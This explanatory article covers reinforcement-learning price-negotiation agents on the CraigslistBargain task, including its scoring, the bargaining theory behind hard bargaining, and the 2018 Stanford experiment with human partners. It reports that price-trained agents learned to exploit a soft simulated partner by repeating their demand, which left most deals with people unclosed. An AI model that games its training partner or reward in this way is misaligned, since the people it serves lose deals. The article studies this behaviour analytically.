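# Hard bargaining learned by reinforcement learning in price-negotiation dialogue

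## The CraigslistBargain task and how a deal is scored

When researchers use reinforcement learning to train a dialogue agent to get a good price, the agent often learns to open with an extreme offer, concede little and let many negotiations fail. *Decoupling Strategy and Generation in Negotiation Dialogues* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2018) reported an early example. Its two agents trained for price alone reached agreement with people in 22 and 31 per cent of conversations, compared with 91 per cent when two people negotiated.

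That experiment used CraigslistBargain, a haggling game built by the same Stanford group. Two people, or a person and a program, play the buyer and seller of a second-hand item and try to agree on a price by chatting. Earlier negotiation datasets came from closed games. In Deal or No Deal, from 2017, two players divide a few books, hats and balls, and much of what they type is simply a demand for one of them. The group wanted talk closer to a real sale, with questions about scratches, hard-luck stories and sweeteners, so they took their items from real advertisements. Other researchers have since reused the dialogues or the listings, so a good part of the evidence on hard bargaining depends on the rules below, especially the scoring.

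### The game

He and colleagues scraped 1,402 postings from the San Francisco Bay Area pages of Craigslist, an American site for classified advertisements, in six categories: housing, furniture, cars, bikes, phones and electronics. They then hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, to play the two roles, and collected 6,682 dialogues with an average of 9.2 turns. (The task description in *CHAI* (2022), a chatbot project built on the same conversations, has 6,682 advertisements. That is the count of dialogues.)

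Both players see the item's description, any photos and the listing price. Only the buyer sees a target price. Each posting yields three scenarios, with the target at 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9 of the listing price. The players take turns writing free-form messages. Either can make a formal offer at any time, which the other can accept or reject. Either can also quit, which ends the task without an agreement. Nearly 80 per cent of the recorded events are plain messages, according to *Exploring Early Prediction of Buyer-Seller Negotiation Outcomes* (2020), and the formal offer usually comes at the end.

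The players neither own the item nor receive it, so their motives come largely from their instructions. These set two competing aims and leave each player to decide how much a lost sale should matter. *The Future of Cognitive Strategy-enhanced Persuasive Dialogue Agents* (2024), a survey, describes both sides as encouraged to reach an agreement while each tries for the better deal. For *A Dynamic Strategy Coach for Effective Negotiation* (2019), a follow-up in the same setting, the researchers told workers to "negotiate hard for a favorable price".

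The public files also differ a little from the published description. Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets and models, has a copy of the data called *craigslist_bargains*. In its preview rows, most of the buyer's targets are near 60%, 76% or 92% of the listing price. For example, a $1,200 mountain bike appears once with a target of $912 and once with a target of $1,104. The different targets affect the scores because the formula divides by the distance between the listing price and the target.

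### From a price to a score

Write *L* for the listing price, *t* for the buyer's target and *p* for the final price. He and colleagues define utility, the score an agent gets from the final price, as a straight line. The buyer scores 1 at the target, the seller scores 1 at the listing price, and both score 0 at the midpoint between the two. Those conditions fix the formulas:

buyer's utility = (*L* + *t* − 2*p*) / (*L* − *t*)

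seller's utility = −(buyer's utility)

A buyer who pays the full listing price therefore scores −1, and so does a seller who sells at the buyer's target. The game is zero-sum, so whatever utility one side gains, the other loses.

He and colleagues give an example dialogue about a ten-year-old television with a new lamp, listed at $275. The buyer's target is $192. The buyer asks about its condition, calls the price a little high for a set of that age and proposes $150. The seller offers $245 with free delivery if the buyer lives near enough. The buyer asks for $225 with delivery, and the seller agrees. The buyer's utility is (275 + 192 − 450) / (275 − 192), which is 17/83, or about 0.20. The seller's is about −0.20. The buyer paid $33 more than the target but still scores slightly above zero because $225 is below $233.50, the midpoint between the target and the listing price.

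Fairness is minus the gap between the two utilities, so an even deal scores 0. Here it is about −0.41. In a zero-sum game, the fairness of a single deal is minus twice the size of either side's utility, so a deal worth 1 to one side has a fairness of −2. Mean fairness over many deals can't be calculated from mean utility this way. If an agent wins half its deals by 1 and loses the other half by 1, its mean utility is 0 but its mean fairness is −2.

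Utility counts only money, so it ignores the free delivery the seller included with the television. Stanford NLP's project page, *CoCoA Collaborative Communicating Agents*, shows another conversation about the same television in which the buyer pays $260 but also gets a DVD player and some films. With a $192 target, that buyer would score about −0.64, the same as if the deal had included no extras. This matters when comparing agents with people because He and colleagues had encouraged their workers to negotiate such side offers.

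The score also depends heavily on the target. For the same $225 deal, the buyer's utility is about −0.27 with a target of $137.50 (half the listing price) and about 2.64 with a target of $247.50 (nine tenths). The formula does not cap utility at 1. Utilities from scenarios with different targets therefore cannot be compared as amounts of money.

### What a failed deal costs

The target is only a suggestion, and buyers sometimes agree to pay more. One buyer of the $1,200 bike, with a target of $912, settled in the chat on $950 and remarked that it was a bit more than planned. That buyer still did well under the formula, scoring about 0.74. The seller has no stated cost. A field called "Bottomline" in the released records holds "None" for both players in the previewed rows, and Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for CraigslistBargains* lists its meaning as "TBD". He and colleagues gave their seller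 agents a bottom line of 0.7 of the listing price, but only as a convention for putting prices on a common scale.

If the television stays unsold, it is hard to say whether anyone has lost, because the task doesn't specify what either side could have done without a deal. The seller might have been better off keeping the television than taking $225, and the buyer might have found another one for $180.

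Other bargaining tasks do settle it, by giving each side a reservation price, which is the lowest price the seller may take or the highest the buyer may pay. Shea and Yu (2024), in *A Fairness-Driven Method for Learning Human-Compatible Negotiation Strategies*, used a business-school exercise about a used car in which the seller cannot go below $12,500 and the buyer cannot go above $13,500. The $1,000 between the limits is the surplus. At $13,000 each side does $500 better than its limit, and if they fail to agree, neither gets any of the surplus. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, gave the buyer a private budget and the seller a private cost, and scored the buyer by surplus share, the part of the gap between budget and cost that it captured. Deal or No Deal doesn't need such limits, because the objects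 are worth points to both players and neither gets any points if they fail to agree.

In CraigslistBargain, failing to reach a deal carries no penalty unless the designer of the training adds one. He et al. assigned −1 to every negotiation that ended without agreement. A buyer also scores −1 by paying the full listing price, and a seller scores −1 by selling at the buyer's target. The penalty therefore makes these prices the two sides' reservation prices, at which a deal scores the same as no deal. The seller agent cannot see the buyer's target, so it lacks the number that sets its own reservation price.

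*Iterative Policy Optimization* (Jiang, Samanta and colleagues, 2025) trained a seller on CraigslistBargain scenarios and stated that neither side received a reservation price, cost or budget. The reward is the sale price divided by the listing price, or 0 if there is no deal. The $225 television sale would earn this seller 0.82, whereas the formula of He and colleagues gives −0.20. Any sale beats no sale under this reward, as if the item had cost the seller nothing. The two rewards therefore give agents quite different reasons to hold out, even on the same listings.

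### How an agent learns to bargain

A policy is the rule an agent uses to pick its next move. Jiang and colleagues write it as π(*a* | *s*), the probability of action *a* in state *s*, where the state is everything both sides have written so far. The action can be a whole reply or a single word. In He and colleagues' system, it is a coarse dialogue act, a short code for the strategic content of an utterance, such as propose(price=150). The reward is a number that scores the result during training. In these tasks, the agent receives it once, when the conversation ends.

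Supervised learning trains a policy to imitate people. The program adjusts its parameters to make each human move in the recorded dialogues as probable as possible, given the moves before it and the item on sale. Training does not take into account whether the human got a good price. The resulting policy approximates average human behaviour, including average concessions.

Reinforcement learning starts from a policy, often one that supervised learning has already produced, and changes it according to the rewards it earns. He and colleagues used policy gradient, one of the simplest methods of this kind. The agent plays out a whole negotiation, drawing each move at random according to its current probabilities, and receives the reward *r*. The method then compares *r* with a baseline *b*, the average reward so far. If *r* is higher, every move in that dialogue becomes somewhat more probable;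 if it is lower, every move becomes less so. In symbols, with θ for the parameters and η for the size of the step, the standard update is

θ ← θ + η Σᵢ ∇θ log pθ(*a*ᵢ | *a*₍<ᵢ₎, *c*) (*r* − *b*)

where *a*ᵢ is the *i*-th action and *c* the scenario. (He and colleagues print a minus sign before η, which looks like a slip, since as written it would push the reward down.)

With a baseline of 0, if a buyer agent closes the television deal at $225, training makes everything it did in the dialogue slightly more likely, with weight 0.20. Closing at $192 would make this push about five times as strong, and a breakdown would push just as hard in the opposite direction. The greeting and the price offer receive the same credit. It takes many dialogues to identify which moves made the difference, and people can rarely supply that many, so He and colleagues ran 5,000 training dialogues against a simulated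 partner, a model that plays the other side. Training therefore favours whatever moves work on that model.

### Hard bargaining and its measures

Hard bargaining means opening with an extreme offer, conceding little or nothing, and accepting a high risk of no deal. A bargainer must do all three. The television buyer opened at $150, well below the target, but this was ordinary haggling because the buyer then raised the offer by $75 and the sale went through. A low agreement rate alone is also weak evidence of hard bargaining, since an agent that writes gibberish will fail to reach deals too.

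Liu and colleagues measure the opening with the first-turn offer ratio, which is the buyer's first price divided by its private budget. Opening at a ratio near 1 reveals the budget, while a low ratio marks an aggressive start. CraigslistBargain gives buyers no budget, and the nearest substitute is the target, which puts the television buyer at 0.78. The two ratios are not comparable, because a buyer can go above its target but not its budget. An opening price that pulls later offers towards it is called an anchor. An extreme opening may act as an anchor, or the other side may ignore it or leave.

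A concession is a move from one's own previous offer towards the other side's. The buyer's first proposal for the television was $125 below the listing price. The buyer then conceded $75 of that gap (60 per cent) and the seller conceded $50 (40 per cent). An agent that bargains as hard as possible concedes nothing. He and colleagues' rule-based parser, which turns utterances into coarse dialogue acts, labels a repeat of the previous offer "insist".

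The agreement rate, the share of negotiations that end in a deal, measures the risk of no deal. Papers differ in which negotiations they count. Liu and colleagues define a measure for tracking training that counts only negotiations where the buyer's budget exceeds the seller's cost, so every failure is a missed opportunity. CraigslistBargain negotiations can't be filtered this way, so some failures to reach a deal may be sensible.

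The agreement rate also does not show which side walked away. When the agent walks away, its policy chose to end the talks. When the partner walks away, the agent may have no tendency to quit and may only have repeated its price until the partner lost patience. Early in the training that Liu and colleagues describe, between iterations 12 and 20 of 60, deals became scarce because the seller kept walking away while the buyer agent went on arguing. The CraigslistBargain event log records whether the buyer or the seller quit, so an analyst can separate the two cases. The training reward is the same whichever side quits, −1 for He and colleagues and 0 for Liu and colleagues.

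## Theory: when a price-based reward favours refusing to concede

Suppose a buyer agent has asked for its target price and the seller has replied with a compromise. The agent can accept, or it can repeat its demand and risk losing the deal. The better choice depends on the agent's payoffs from the compromise, the target price and no deal, and on the probability that the seller gives in.

Let a deal at the agent's target pay 1, the compromise pay *s* and a failed negotiation pay −*k*, so that *k* is the size of the no-deal penalty. If the agent insists, the partner gives in with probability *q*, and otherwise the talks fail. Insisting therefore earns *q* − (1 − *q*)*k* on average, which beats the compromise when

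*q* > (*s* + *k*) / (1 + *k*)

The right-hand side is the insistence threshold. On CraigslistBargain a deal at the midpoint has a reward of 0, so with *k* = 1 the threshold is 1/2, and an agent should refuse the midpoint whenever its partner is more likely than not to give in. With *k* = 0 the threshold is *s*, so an agent should refuse a compromise worth 0.6 if its partner gives in more than 60 per cent of the time, and should refuse a midpoint deal if there is any chance that its partner will give in.

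With a penalty of 1, failing to reach a deal is exactly as bad for the agent as conceding everything, so the agent loses nothing by holding out against a partner that won't move from its full demand.

Whether the reward favours holding out depends on how the payoff for failure compares with the payoffs for the available deals, not just on whether it is negative. He and colleagues gave a failed negotiation −1, while Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, define a bargaining game in which no deal pays 0. In both, failure pays the same as a deal at the agent's own limit, so the agent should refuse an even split only if the other side gives in more than half the time. Jiang and colleagues rewarded their seller with the sale price divided by the listing price, and also gave 0 for no deal. If the buyer's target is 70 per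 cent of the listing price, even a sale at that target pays 0.7, and a midpoint sale pays 0.85. The seller should therefore hold out for the full price only if the buyer gives in more than 85 per cent of the time.

### An old calculation with half of it missing

Economists have long used nearly the same formula. *Outside options and confidence in Zeuthen-Hicks bargaining* (Dias and Vetschera, 2019) describes a model in which each side calculates its critical probability, the highest risk of breakdown at which it would rather hold out than accept the other's offer. With the payoffs above, this probability is (1 − *s*) / (1 + *k*), or one minus the insistence threshold.

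In the Zeuthen-Hicks model, the side with the lower critical probability makes the next concession. If both sides' utility functions are concave, the concessions lead to the Nash bargaining solution, the deal that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over no deal. An agent trained on its own reward considers only its own side of this comparison. How much the partner stands to lose affects that reward only through the partner's behaviour.

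Even the full model normally assumes that both sides have the same view of what they would lose by failing to agree. Crawford (1980), in *A Note on the Zeuthen-Harsanyi Theory of Bargaining*, showed that small departures from that assumption can change the model's conclusions a great deal. CraigslistBargain departs from it widely, because the trained agent receives a penalty of −1 for failing to agree, while the person it negotiates with has no stated penalty.

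If the agent insists with probability *m*, its expected reward is *m*[*q* − (1 − *q*)*k*] + (1 − *m*)*s*, which is linear in *m*. The best policy is therefore either always to insist or never to insist, except exactly at the threshold. With *k* = 1 and a midpoint compromise, always insisting is optimal against a partner that gives in 51 per cent of the time. The agent then fails to reach a deal in 49 per cent of negotiations, and its average reward is 0.02 higher than if it always compromised.

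In a real conversation the partner has several chances to give in. Suppose that each time the agent repeats its price, the partner accepts with probability *h*, quits with probability *w* and otherwise keeps talking. With no limit on turns, it eventually accepts with probability *h* / (*h* + *w*). If *h* is 4 per cent and *w* is 1 per cent, the partner eventually accepts in 80 per cent of conversations. If it never quits, it always accepts eventually. This resembles the weakness that He and colleagues identified in their simulated partner, which often agreed after the agent had insisted for a few turns.

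### How much to demand

An agent can also choose a demand somewhere between the midpoint and its target. Let *x* be the utility it asks for, from 0 at the midpoint to 1 at the target, and let the partner accept with probability 1 − *ax*. The number *a* is then the chance that the partner refuses a full demand. The expected reward is

*x*(1 − *ax*) − *kax*

The first term is the value of a deal times its probability, and the second is the penalty times the probability of failure. Setting the derivative, 1 − 2*ax* − *ka*, to zero gives the best demand:

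*x*\* = (1/*a* − *k*) / 2

The agent should demand 1 if the formula gives more than 1, and 0 if the formula gives less than 0. The values of *a* below are illustrative, not measured, and real partners may not respond linearly.

| Chance of refusing a full demand (*a*) | No-deal penalty (*k*) | Best demand | Chance of a deal | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 0.60 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 1 | 80% | 0.80 |
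| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 75% | 0.125 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 50% | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 0.125 | 90% | 0.0125 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.625 | 50% | 0.3125 |

With the same penalty in both cases, the best policy is to demand everything from the soft partner (*a* = 0.2) but barely more than the midpoint from the tough one (*a* = 0.8). Removing the penalty raises the best demand against the tough partner fivefold and cuts the chance of a deal from 90 to 50 per cent.

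A penalty of 1 does not change the demand against the soft partner. The formula gives 2 with the penalty and 2.5 without it, and the cap reduces both to 1. The cap is a simplification, since the CraigslistBargain formula has none. Without the cap, a demand of 2 would earn 0.8 on average against this partner, so the agent would do better by asking for more than its target.

A larger penalty lowers the best demand only if the training partner sometimes refuses. At *a* = 0.2, the penalty must exceed 3 before the best demand drops below 1. If the partner refuses a full demand only one time in a hundred, the penalty must exceed 98, so even the −20 used in later offline work would leave the agent demanding everything.

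### Misjudging the partner

An agent trained against the soft partner learns to demand 1. If it then meets the tough partner, it gets a deal 20 per cent of the time and earns 0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × 1 = −0.6 on average. In training the same policy earned +0.6. (The 20 per cent happens to be near the agreement rate of one of the Stanford agents, but *a* = 0.8 is an invented number.)

An agent trained against the tough partner makes the opposite mistake. It demands 0.125, which earns about 0.10 against the soft partner, where a full demand would have earned 0.60. This timid agent falls about 0.50 short of the best it could have done, compared with about 0.61 for the overconfident agent. But it reaches agreement in 97.5 per cent of its negotiations, so the problem would not be visible in its agreement rate.

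Training the agent with both the soft and the tough partner helps. If it meets each half the time and can't tell them apart, it faces an average refusal rate of 0.5, and its best demand is 0.5. With that demand, it earns 0.35 from the soft partner and −0.10 from the tough one, for an average of 0.125. With the full demand, it would average 0.

The analysis so far treats the partner as a fixed curve, but a real partner also chooses what to demand. *Back to Bargaining Basics* (Rasmusen, 2020) analyses a game where both players choose how tough to be and more toughness always raises the risk of breakdown. In the game's symmetric form, the only equilibrium is an even split. In an equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing only their own strategy, but a partner that stays fixed throughout training never adjusts its strategy at all.

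### Rubinstein: patience and the cost of delay

*Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model* (Rubinstein, 1982) studies two players who take turns proposing how to divide a pie of size 1. After each proposal, the other player either accepts or refuses and continues the bargaining. The players have a reason to agree because delay leaves them worse off.

Suppose each refusal multiplies the value of a deal to both players by a factor δ, which is less than 1. Let *M* be the share that a proposer can keep. The responder could refuse and become the proposer next turn, which is worth δ*M* today, so the current proposer has to offer exactly that much. Then *M* = 1 − δ*M*, so *M* = 1 / (1 + δ). With δ = 0.9, the opening proposer keeps about 53 per cent, and the responder accepts at once. If the players differ in patience, the opening proposer keeps (1 − δ₂) / (1 − δ₁δ₂), where δ₁ is its own factor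 and δ₂ is the responder's. With δ₁ = 0.95 and δ₂ = 0.9, that is about 69 per cent.

An extreme opening offer fails in this game, even from a stubborn proposer, because the responder knows it can do better by waiting one turn. Bargaining costs can still produce very lopsided deals. Rubinstein proved that when each round costs each player a fixed amount, the player who proposes first gets the whole pie if its cost is lower.

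Two of the assumptions fail when a dialogue agent is trained against a fixed partner. The partner follows a learned or programmed policy and doesn't reason about the consequences of refusing. The CraigslistBargain score also doesn't penalize delay, so a deal after twenty turns is worth as much as the same deal after two. With δ = 1 for both players, the patience formula becomes 0/0 and gives no prediction.

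### Myerson and Satterthwaite: private limits

In Rubinstein's game the players know each other's preferences. *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (Myerson and Satterthwaite, 1983) studies a buyer and a seller who each know only their own value for an object. It assumes that the two values are independent, that each can fall anywhere in a known range and that the ranges overlap. Both traders are risk neutral, either can decline to take part and no outsider subsidises the trade. Under those conditions, no bargaining rules can guarantee a sale whenever the buyer values the object more than the seller does.

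Each side gains by misstating what the item is worth to them. A buyer who admits to a high value will pay more, so buyers bid low, and sellers ask high for the same reason. Some trades that would benefit both then fail because the bid is below the asking price.

In their example, both values are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The best possible rules produce a sale only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 1/4. One simple game achieves this. Both sides name a price at the same time, and they trade at the average if the buyer's price is higher. In equilibrium, the seller asks for two thirds of its value plus 1/4, and the buyer bids two thirds of its value plus 1/12. On a scale of $0 to $100, a seller who values a lamp at $40 asks for $51.67, and a buyer who values it at $60 bids $48.33. They don't trade, although a sale would have made them $20 better off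 in total.

That threshold rules out trade for about 44 per cent of the pairs who could have gained from it. Most of these lost trades would have produced only small gains, so the pairs still capture about 84 per cent of the possible gains. Rational traders can therefore bargain as well as possible and still fail to reach a deal fairly often.

The theorem can't justify failures between two agents trained on the reward of He and colleagues, though. It doesn't apply to them because the ranges of the two limits never overlap. Their reward makes any price between the buyer's target and the listing price better than failure for both sides. The highest target they set is 90 per cent of the listing price, so a sale at 95 per cent would always be better for both sides than no deal, and the seller can see this without knowing the target.

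The theorem bears more directly on tasks with hidden budgets and costs. Bergemann and colleagues cite it as context for their finding that even the strongest language models left some gains unrealised. But it describes equilibrium play, where each side responds well to the other, so it limits what two rational traders can achieve without predicting how often a trained model will fail. The limit also depends on the assumption that a trader's value for the object is independent of how much money that trader has. Garratt and Pycia (2014), in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, drop this assumption and show that fully efficient trade is then sometimes possible.

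Private information still matters against a fixed partner, because it can produce the acceptance curve. If the partner's hidden limit is equally likely to be anywhere between the midpoint and the agent's target, the partner accepts a demand of *x* with probability 1 − *x*. With no penalty for failing to agree, the agent's best demand is 0.5, which fails half the time even though the partner accepts every offer within its limit.

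### Abreu and Gul: why it pays to look stubborn

Abreu and Gul (2000), in *Bargaining and Reputation*, come closest to explaining hard bargaining as a deliberate strategy. In their model, each player has a small chance of being an obstinate type rather than a rational one. An obstinate player always demands the same share, accepts that share or more, and rejects anything less. A rational player can imitate an obstinate one, and its opponent can't tell which type it is facing.

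When the two sides have made incompatible demands, the game becomes a war of attrition. Each waits for the other to concede, and the longer a player holds out, the more likely it seems that the player is obstinate. The player with the weaker reputation for obstinacy has to offset that weakness by conceding at the start with some probability.

Suppose a buyer and a seller are equally impatient and each demands 70 per cent of the surplus. If each has a 5 per cent chance of being obstinate, a rational player expects 30 per cent, the same as it would get by conceding immediately. If the seller's chance rises to 10 per cent, the buyer is half as likely as the seller to be obstinate, and in equilibrium the buyer concedes at once with probability 1/2. A rational seller who pretends to be obstinate then expects 0.5 × 70 + 0.5 × 30 = 50 per cent of the surplus, 20 percentage points more than before,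 while a rational buyer still expects 30 per cent.

The effect is stronger if only one side might be obstinate. Abreu and Gul credit Myerson's 1991 textbook with showing that, when offers are frequent, the other side agrees to the obstinate type's demand almost immediately.

An agent that has learned never to move from its target behaves like an obstinate type. But the theory also requires the partner to hold beliefs about the agent and revise them during the talks, and each side to know how much the other loses from delay. The agent's training lacks these conditions. A fixed simulated partner may give in after repeated demands, but only because its policy makes that reply likely, and the agent can learn to exploit this without any reputation being involved.

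The theory also gives players no option to walk away. A player who has lost hope concedes, because a small share is better than none. In the symmetric example, each player has a 5 per cent chance of being obstinate, and they fail to agree only when both are, or one time in 400. Together they still lose more than 40 per cent of the surplus to delay. A person on CraigslistBargain can quit at any time with no stated loss, and may prefer that to rewarding a stubborn partner. A standoff that would end in a late agreement in Abreu and Gul's model may therefore end in no deal.

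### When to expect hard bargaining

Together, the arithmetic and the theories predict hard bargaining when the training partner tends to give in and rarely quits, a late deal earns the same reward as an early one, and failing to agree earns only slightly less than the worst deal. Training with a single soft partner makes it more likely. Such an agent should reach agreement fairly often in training but lose deals with people who are more willing to walk away than its training partner was.

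The agent should learn to compromise when partners refuse large demands often enough for it to learn from the refusals, and when failing to reach a deal earns much less reward than a modest deal. Raising the penalty for failure should help only if the training partner sometimes walks away or refuses. Training against a mixture of partners should also moderate the agent's demands. If delay reduces the reward, holding out becomes less attractive, although a very patient agent facing an impatient partner could still get most of the surplus.

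None of these formulas accounts for wording. A more fluent agent might persuade its partner to accept more often, which would lower *a* and make a larger demand worthwhile. Better language could therefore make an agent more pleasant to talk to without reducing its incentive to refuse to concede.

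## Simulated training tested on people: the 2018 Stanford experiment

In 2018, He and colleagues at Stanford set out to improve the language of dialogue agents trained by reinforcement learning, which was known to turn ungrammatical or repetitive as training pushed for reward. They used reinforcement learning only to choose the strategic move and took the wording from sentences that people had written. They then had their agents negotiate with strangers online. The language improved, but the agent trained for price would not move from its offer, and most people would not accept that offer.

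### Parser, manager and generator

The system has three parts, which the earlier television example can illustrate. Suppose an agent is selling the television for $275, and the buyer writes that this is a little high for a ten-year-old model and asks, "How about 150?"

The parser uses handwritten rules to turn the message into a coarse dialogue act. It looks for prices and keywords, goes down an ordered list of patterns and outputs the act for the first pattern that matches. The first price in a conversation becomes *propose* and a new price becomes *counter*. A "no" or "not" gives *disagree*, an opening question word gives *inquire*, and a complaint such as "too high" without a price gives *vague-price*. A message that fits no pattern becomes *unknown*. To distinguish prices from other numbers, such as ages and sizes, the parser treats a number as a price if it has a dollar sign, or if it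 is at most 1.5 times the listing price and the words on either side are ones that surround prices in the training dialogues. In the example it outputs propose(price=150).

The manager chooses a reply in the same code. It is a neural network built from LSTMs, which process a sequence one item at a time, and it learns from human dialogues which act tends to follow which. He and colleagues put all prices on the agent's own scale, with its target at 1 and its bottom line at 0, and round them to two decimals, so that the network can apply what it learns to both a television and a car. The seller's target is the listing price and its bottom line is 70 per cent of that, here $192.50. The buyer's $150 is −0.52 on the seller's scale, and a counter-offer of $245 is 0.64. A buyer agent has its own target at 1 and the listing price at 0.

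The generator words the counter-offer. It searches a store of human messages, with the prices blanked out, for counter-offers made in reply to a proposal. It ranks these by how closely the preceding message resembles the buyer's latest one, giving rare words more weight. Then it draws one of the top candidates at random, favouring sentences that a simple model of word sequences rates as likely, and fills in the price, $245.

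The parser and the generator can use the whole conversation, but the manager gets only the codes and the details of the scenario, a restriction that He and colleagues chose in order to keep reinforcement learning from going wrong. One drawback, which they do not discuss, is that a polite refusal and an exasperated one can both reach the manager as *disagree*, leaving it little information about whether a person is about to give up.

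### Two ways of imitating people

For comparison, the group also built a word-level agent that doesn't use the codes. It reads the last three messages and the scenario, then writes its reply one word at a time. Reinforcement learning can therefore change any word this agent writes, but only the choice of act and price in the act-level agent.

Both agents began with supervised learning on the human dialogues, which the Hugging Face copy splits into 5,247 for training, 597 for validation and 838 for testing. Two published conversations about a fitness tracker listed at $60 show that the agents already bargained differently at this stage. The word-level buyer hesitated, offered $52 on the odd condition that the seller come and pick the tracker up, and then agreed to the full $60 as soon as the seller repeated it. The act-level buyer opened at $36. When the seller came down to $50, it offered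 $49, and the seller accepted.

The word-level agent was weak because it learned to imitate likely replies. Phrases such as "deal" and "i can do that" are very common in negotiations, so it produced them often and thereby agreed to offers. Its average utility in deals with people was −0.32, compared with 0.06 for the act-level agent.

He and colleagues are inconsistent about which of the two agents is closer to human behaviour. In the text, they say the word-level agent matches human statistics better, but in the caption to the results they say the act-level agents do. The results mostly support the caption, because the act-level agent is closer to people on utility and agreement rate, while the word-level agent is closer only on conversation length.

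### Training against a partner that never changes

Each reinforcement-learning run started with a supervised agent and trained it over 5,000 dialogues against a simulated partner, another supervised model that stayed fixed. He and colleagues then kept the version of the agent with the highest reward on the validation data, presumably the one that did best against the same partner.

The paper gives the supervised word-level model as an example of the partners used in training. If the price-trained agents practised against that model, their partner was one that would pay $60 for a $60 tracker after being asked twice.

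The group rewarded agents for utility, fairness or the number of messages. All three rewards assign −1 to a failed negotiation, but how bad that is relative to a deal depends on the reward. Under the utility reward, failure is as bad as conceding everything. Under the fairness reward, a deal at either side's full target is worth −2, so failure is preferable to any deal in which one side's utility exceeds 0.5. For the television, an agent rewarded only for fairness should let the negotiation fail rather than close below $212.75 or above $254.25. Under the length reward, an agent that fails forfeits the reward for a long conversation, so it should keep talking but still reach a deal.

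The group used reinforcement learning to train two kinds of agent, once with each of three rewards, which produced six agents. It also tested the two supervised agents and a partly handwritten hybrid, for a total of nine systems.

### Results with people

He He and colleagues recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk and paired each at random with one of the nine systems or with another worker. Afterwards the worker rated whether the partner had "demonstrated reasonable human behavior", from 1 (not at all) to 5 (definitely). The table gives the results on CraigslistBargain.

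| Negotiator | Human-likeness | Utility | Fairness | Agreement rate | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4.3 | −0.07 | −0.14 | 0.91 | 10.2 |
| Supervised, word-level | 3.0 | −0.32 | −0.64 | 0.75 | 7.8 |
| Supervised, act-level | 3.3 | 0.06 | −0.12 | 0.84 | 14.0 |
| Hybrid with handwritten price rules | 3.6 | 0.23 | −0.46 | 0.75 | 11.4 |
| Trained for utility, word-level | 1.7 | 1.00 | −2.00 | 0.31 | 2.5 |
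| Trained for utility, act-level | 2.8 | 1.00 | −2.00 | 0.22 | 6.7 |
| Trained for fairness, word-level | 1.8 | −0.62 | −1.24 | 0.75 | 9.4 |
| Trained for fairness, act-level | 3.0 | −0.28 | −0.56 | 0.68 | 7.1 |
| Trained for length, word-level | 1.9 | −0.79 | −1.58 | 0.85 | 13.8 |
| Trained for length, act-level | 3.0 | 0.89 | −1.78 | 0.40 | 11.8 |

It is hard to judge how far to trust small differences in this table, because He and colleagues do not report how many conversations each system had and give significance tests only for human-likeness. The numbers may also have differed between systems, since Stanford NLP's guide to the chat website's software warns that the share of conversations each system gets only approximates the share the operator sets. If each system had 50 conversations, a measured agreement rate of 22 per cent would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about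 13 to 35 per cent. Chance could then easily explain the gap between the two price-trained agents, at 22 and 31 per cent, but not the gap between 22 per cent and the supervised agent's 84 per cent.

The results also pool buyers with sellers and easy targets with difficult ones. The price-trained agents' average utility of 1.00 is what an agent scores by closing at exactly its own target, which for a seller means refusing any discount. A buyer with a target of 90 per cent of the listing price is asking for very little, but many sellers would find a target of 50 per cent insulting. Quite possibly, most of the deals came from the mild cases, and then 22 per cent would overstate how often people give in to an extreme demand.

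### What separating strategy from wording fixed

After training, the word-level agents could barely hold a conversation. The price-trained agent nearly always opened with "i can pick it up" and then stated its target price, and its conversations lasted two or three messages. Its three most frequent sentences made up 81.6 per cent of everything it wrote. For the agents trained for fairness and for length, the figure was 100 per cent. As the buyer in one conversation, the length-trained agent twice told the seller that the fitness tracker for sale was "in good condition condition".

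The act-level agents avoided this. Among agents trained for utility, human-likeness was 2.8 with the codes and 1.7 without them, and the gaps for the other two rewards were about as large. Much of this follows from the design, because reinforcement learning never changes the generator and so cannot damage sentences that people wrote. The manager could still have learned to keep choosing the same act, but the agents kept some variety there too. For instance, questions are a sensible way to prolong a conversation, and they made up 42.4 per cent of the length-trained act-level agent's messages when it was the buyer, against 30.2 per cent for the other models.

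The comparison may slightly overstate the advantage of the codes. Researchers already had a partial remedy for drifting language, which was to alternate reinforcement-learning updates with further supervised training on human text. He and colleagues left this remedy out on Deal or No Deal, their second test, so that both kinds of agent would learn under the same conditions, and they do not mention using it on CraigslistBargain. A word-level agent trained this way might have scored better than 1.7.

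Separating strategy from wording did not soften the bargaining. The two price-trained agents had the same average utility, 1.00. The act-level agent had better language and longer conversations, with 6.7 messages per conversation instead of 2.5, but it reached agreement with people less often than the word-level agent. The same was true for the other two rewards. This fits the earlier point about incentives, since the generator does not change what the manager gains by refusing to concede.

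Fluent wording can make the problem harder to spot. The Register's *Those Stanford whiz kids have done it again*, a news story about the experiment, included a conversation about the fitness tracker and said the bot "does the job even though no deal is reached". The story mentioned the penalty for failing to agree, but not how often the price-trained agents incurred it.

### Why people refused

He et al. blame the simulated partner. It had learned from conversations between people, and it often agreed after the agent had insisted on a price for a few turns. Real people became annoyed with a partner that would not compromise.

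A plausible reason for the difference, which the group did not test, is that the human dialogues contain few examples of how people respond to someone who keeps repeating one number. In most of those dialogues, both sides make concessions and reach a deal. A model trained on them learns that agreement usually follows several rounds of haggling, and it applies this pattern even when the other side hasn't moved.

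The results give the explanation some support. The three agents with a utility of 0.89 or more reached agreement in 22 to 40 per cent of conversations, while every other system reached it in at least 68 per cent. A dislike of talking to an obvious machine fits the results much less well, because some of the least human-like agents reached plenty of deals. The length-trained word-level agent scored only 1.9 for human-likeness but had an agreement rate of 85 per cent, because it ended up accepting whatever the other side wanted.

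The human-likeness ratings need some caution for the same reason. The workers judged whether their partner's behaviour was reasonable, and someone who had spent five minutes with a seller that refused to compromise might rate it lower however natural its sentences were. So part of the gap between the price-trained act-level agent (2.8) and its supervised starting point (3.3) may reflect strategy rather than language.

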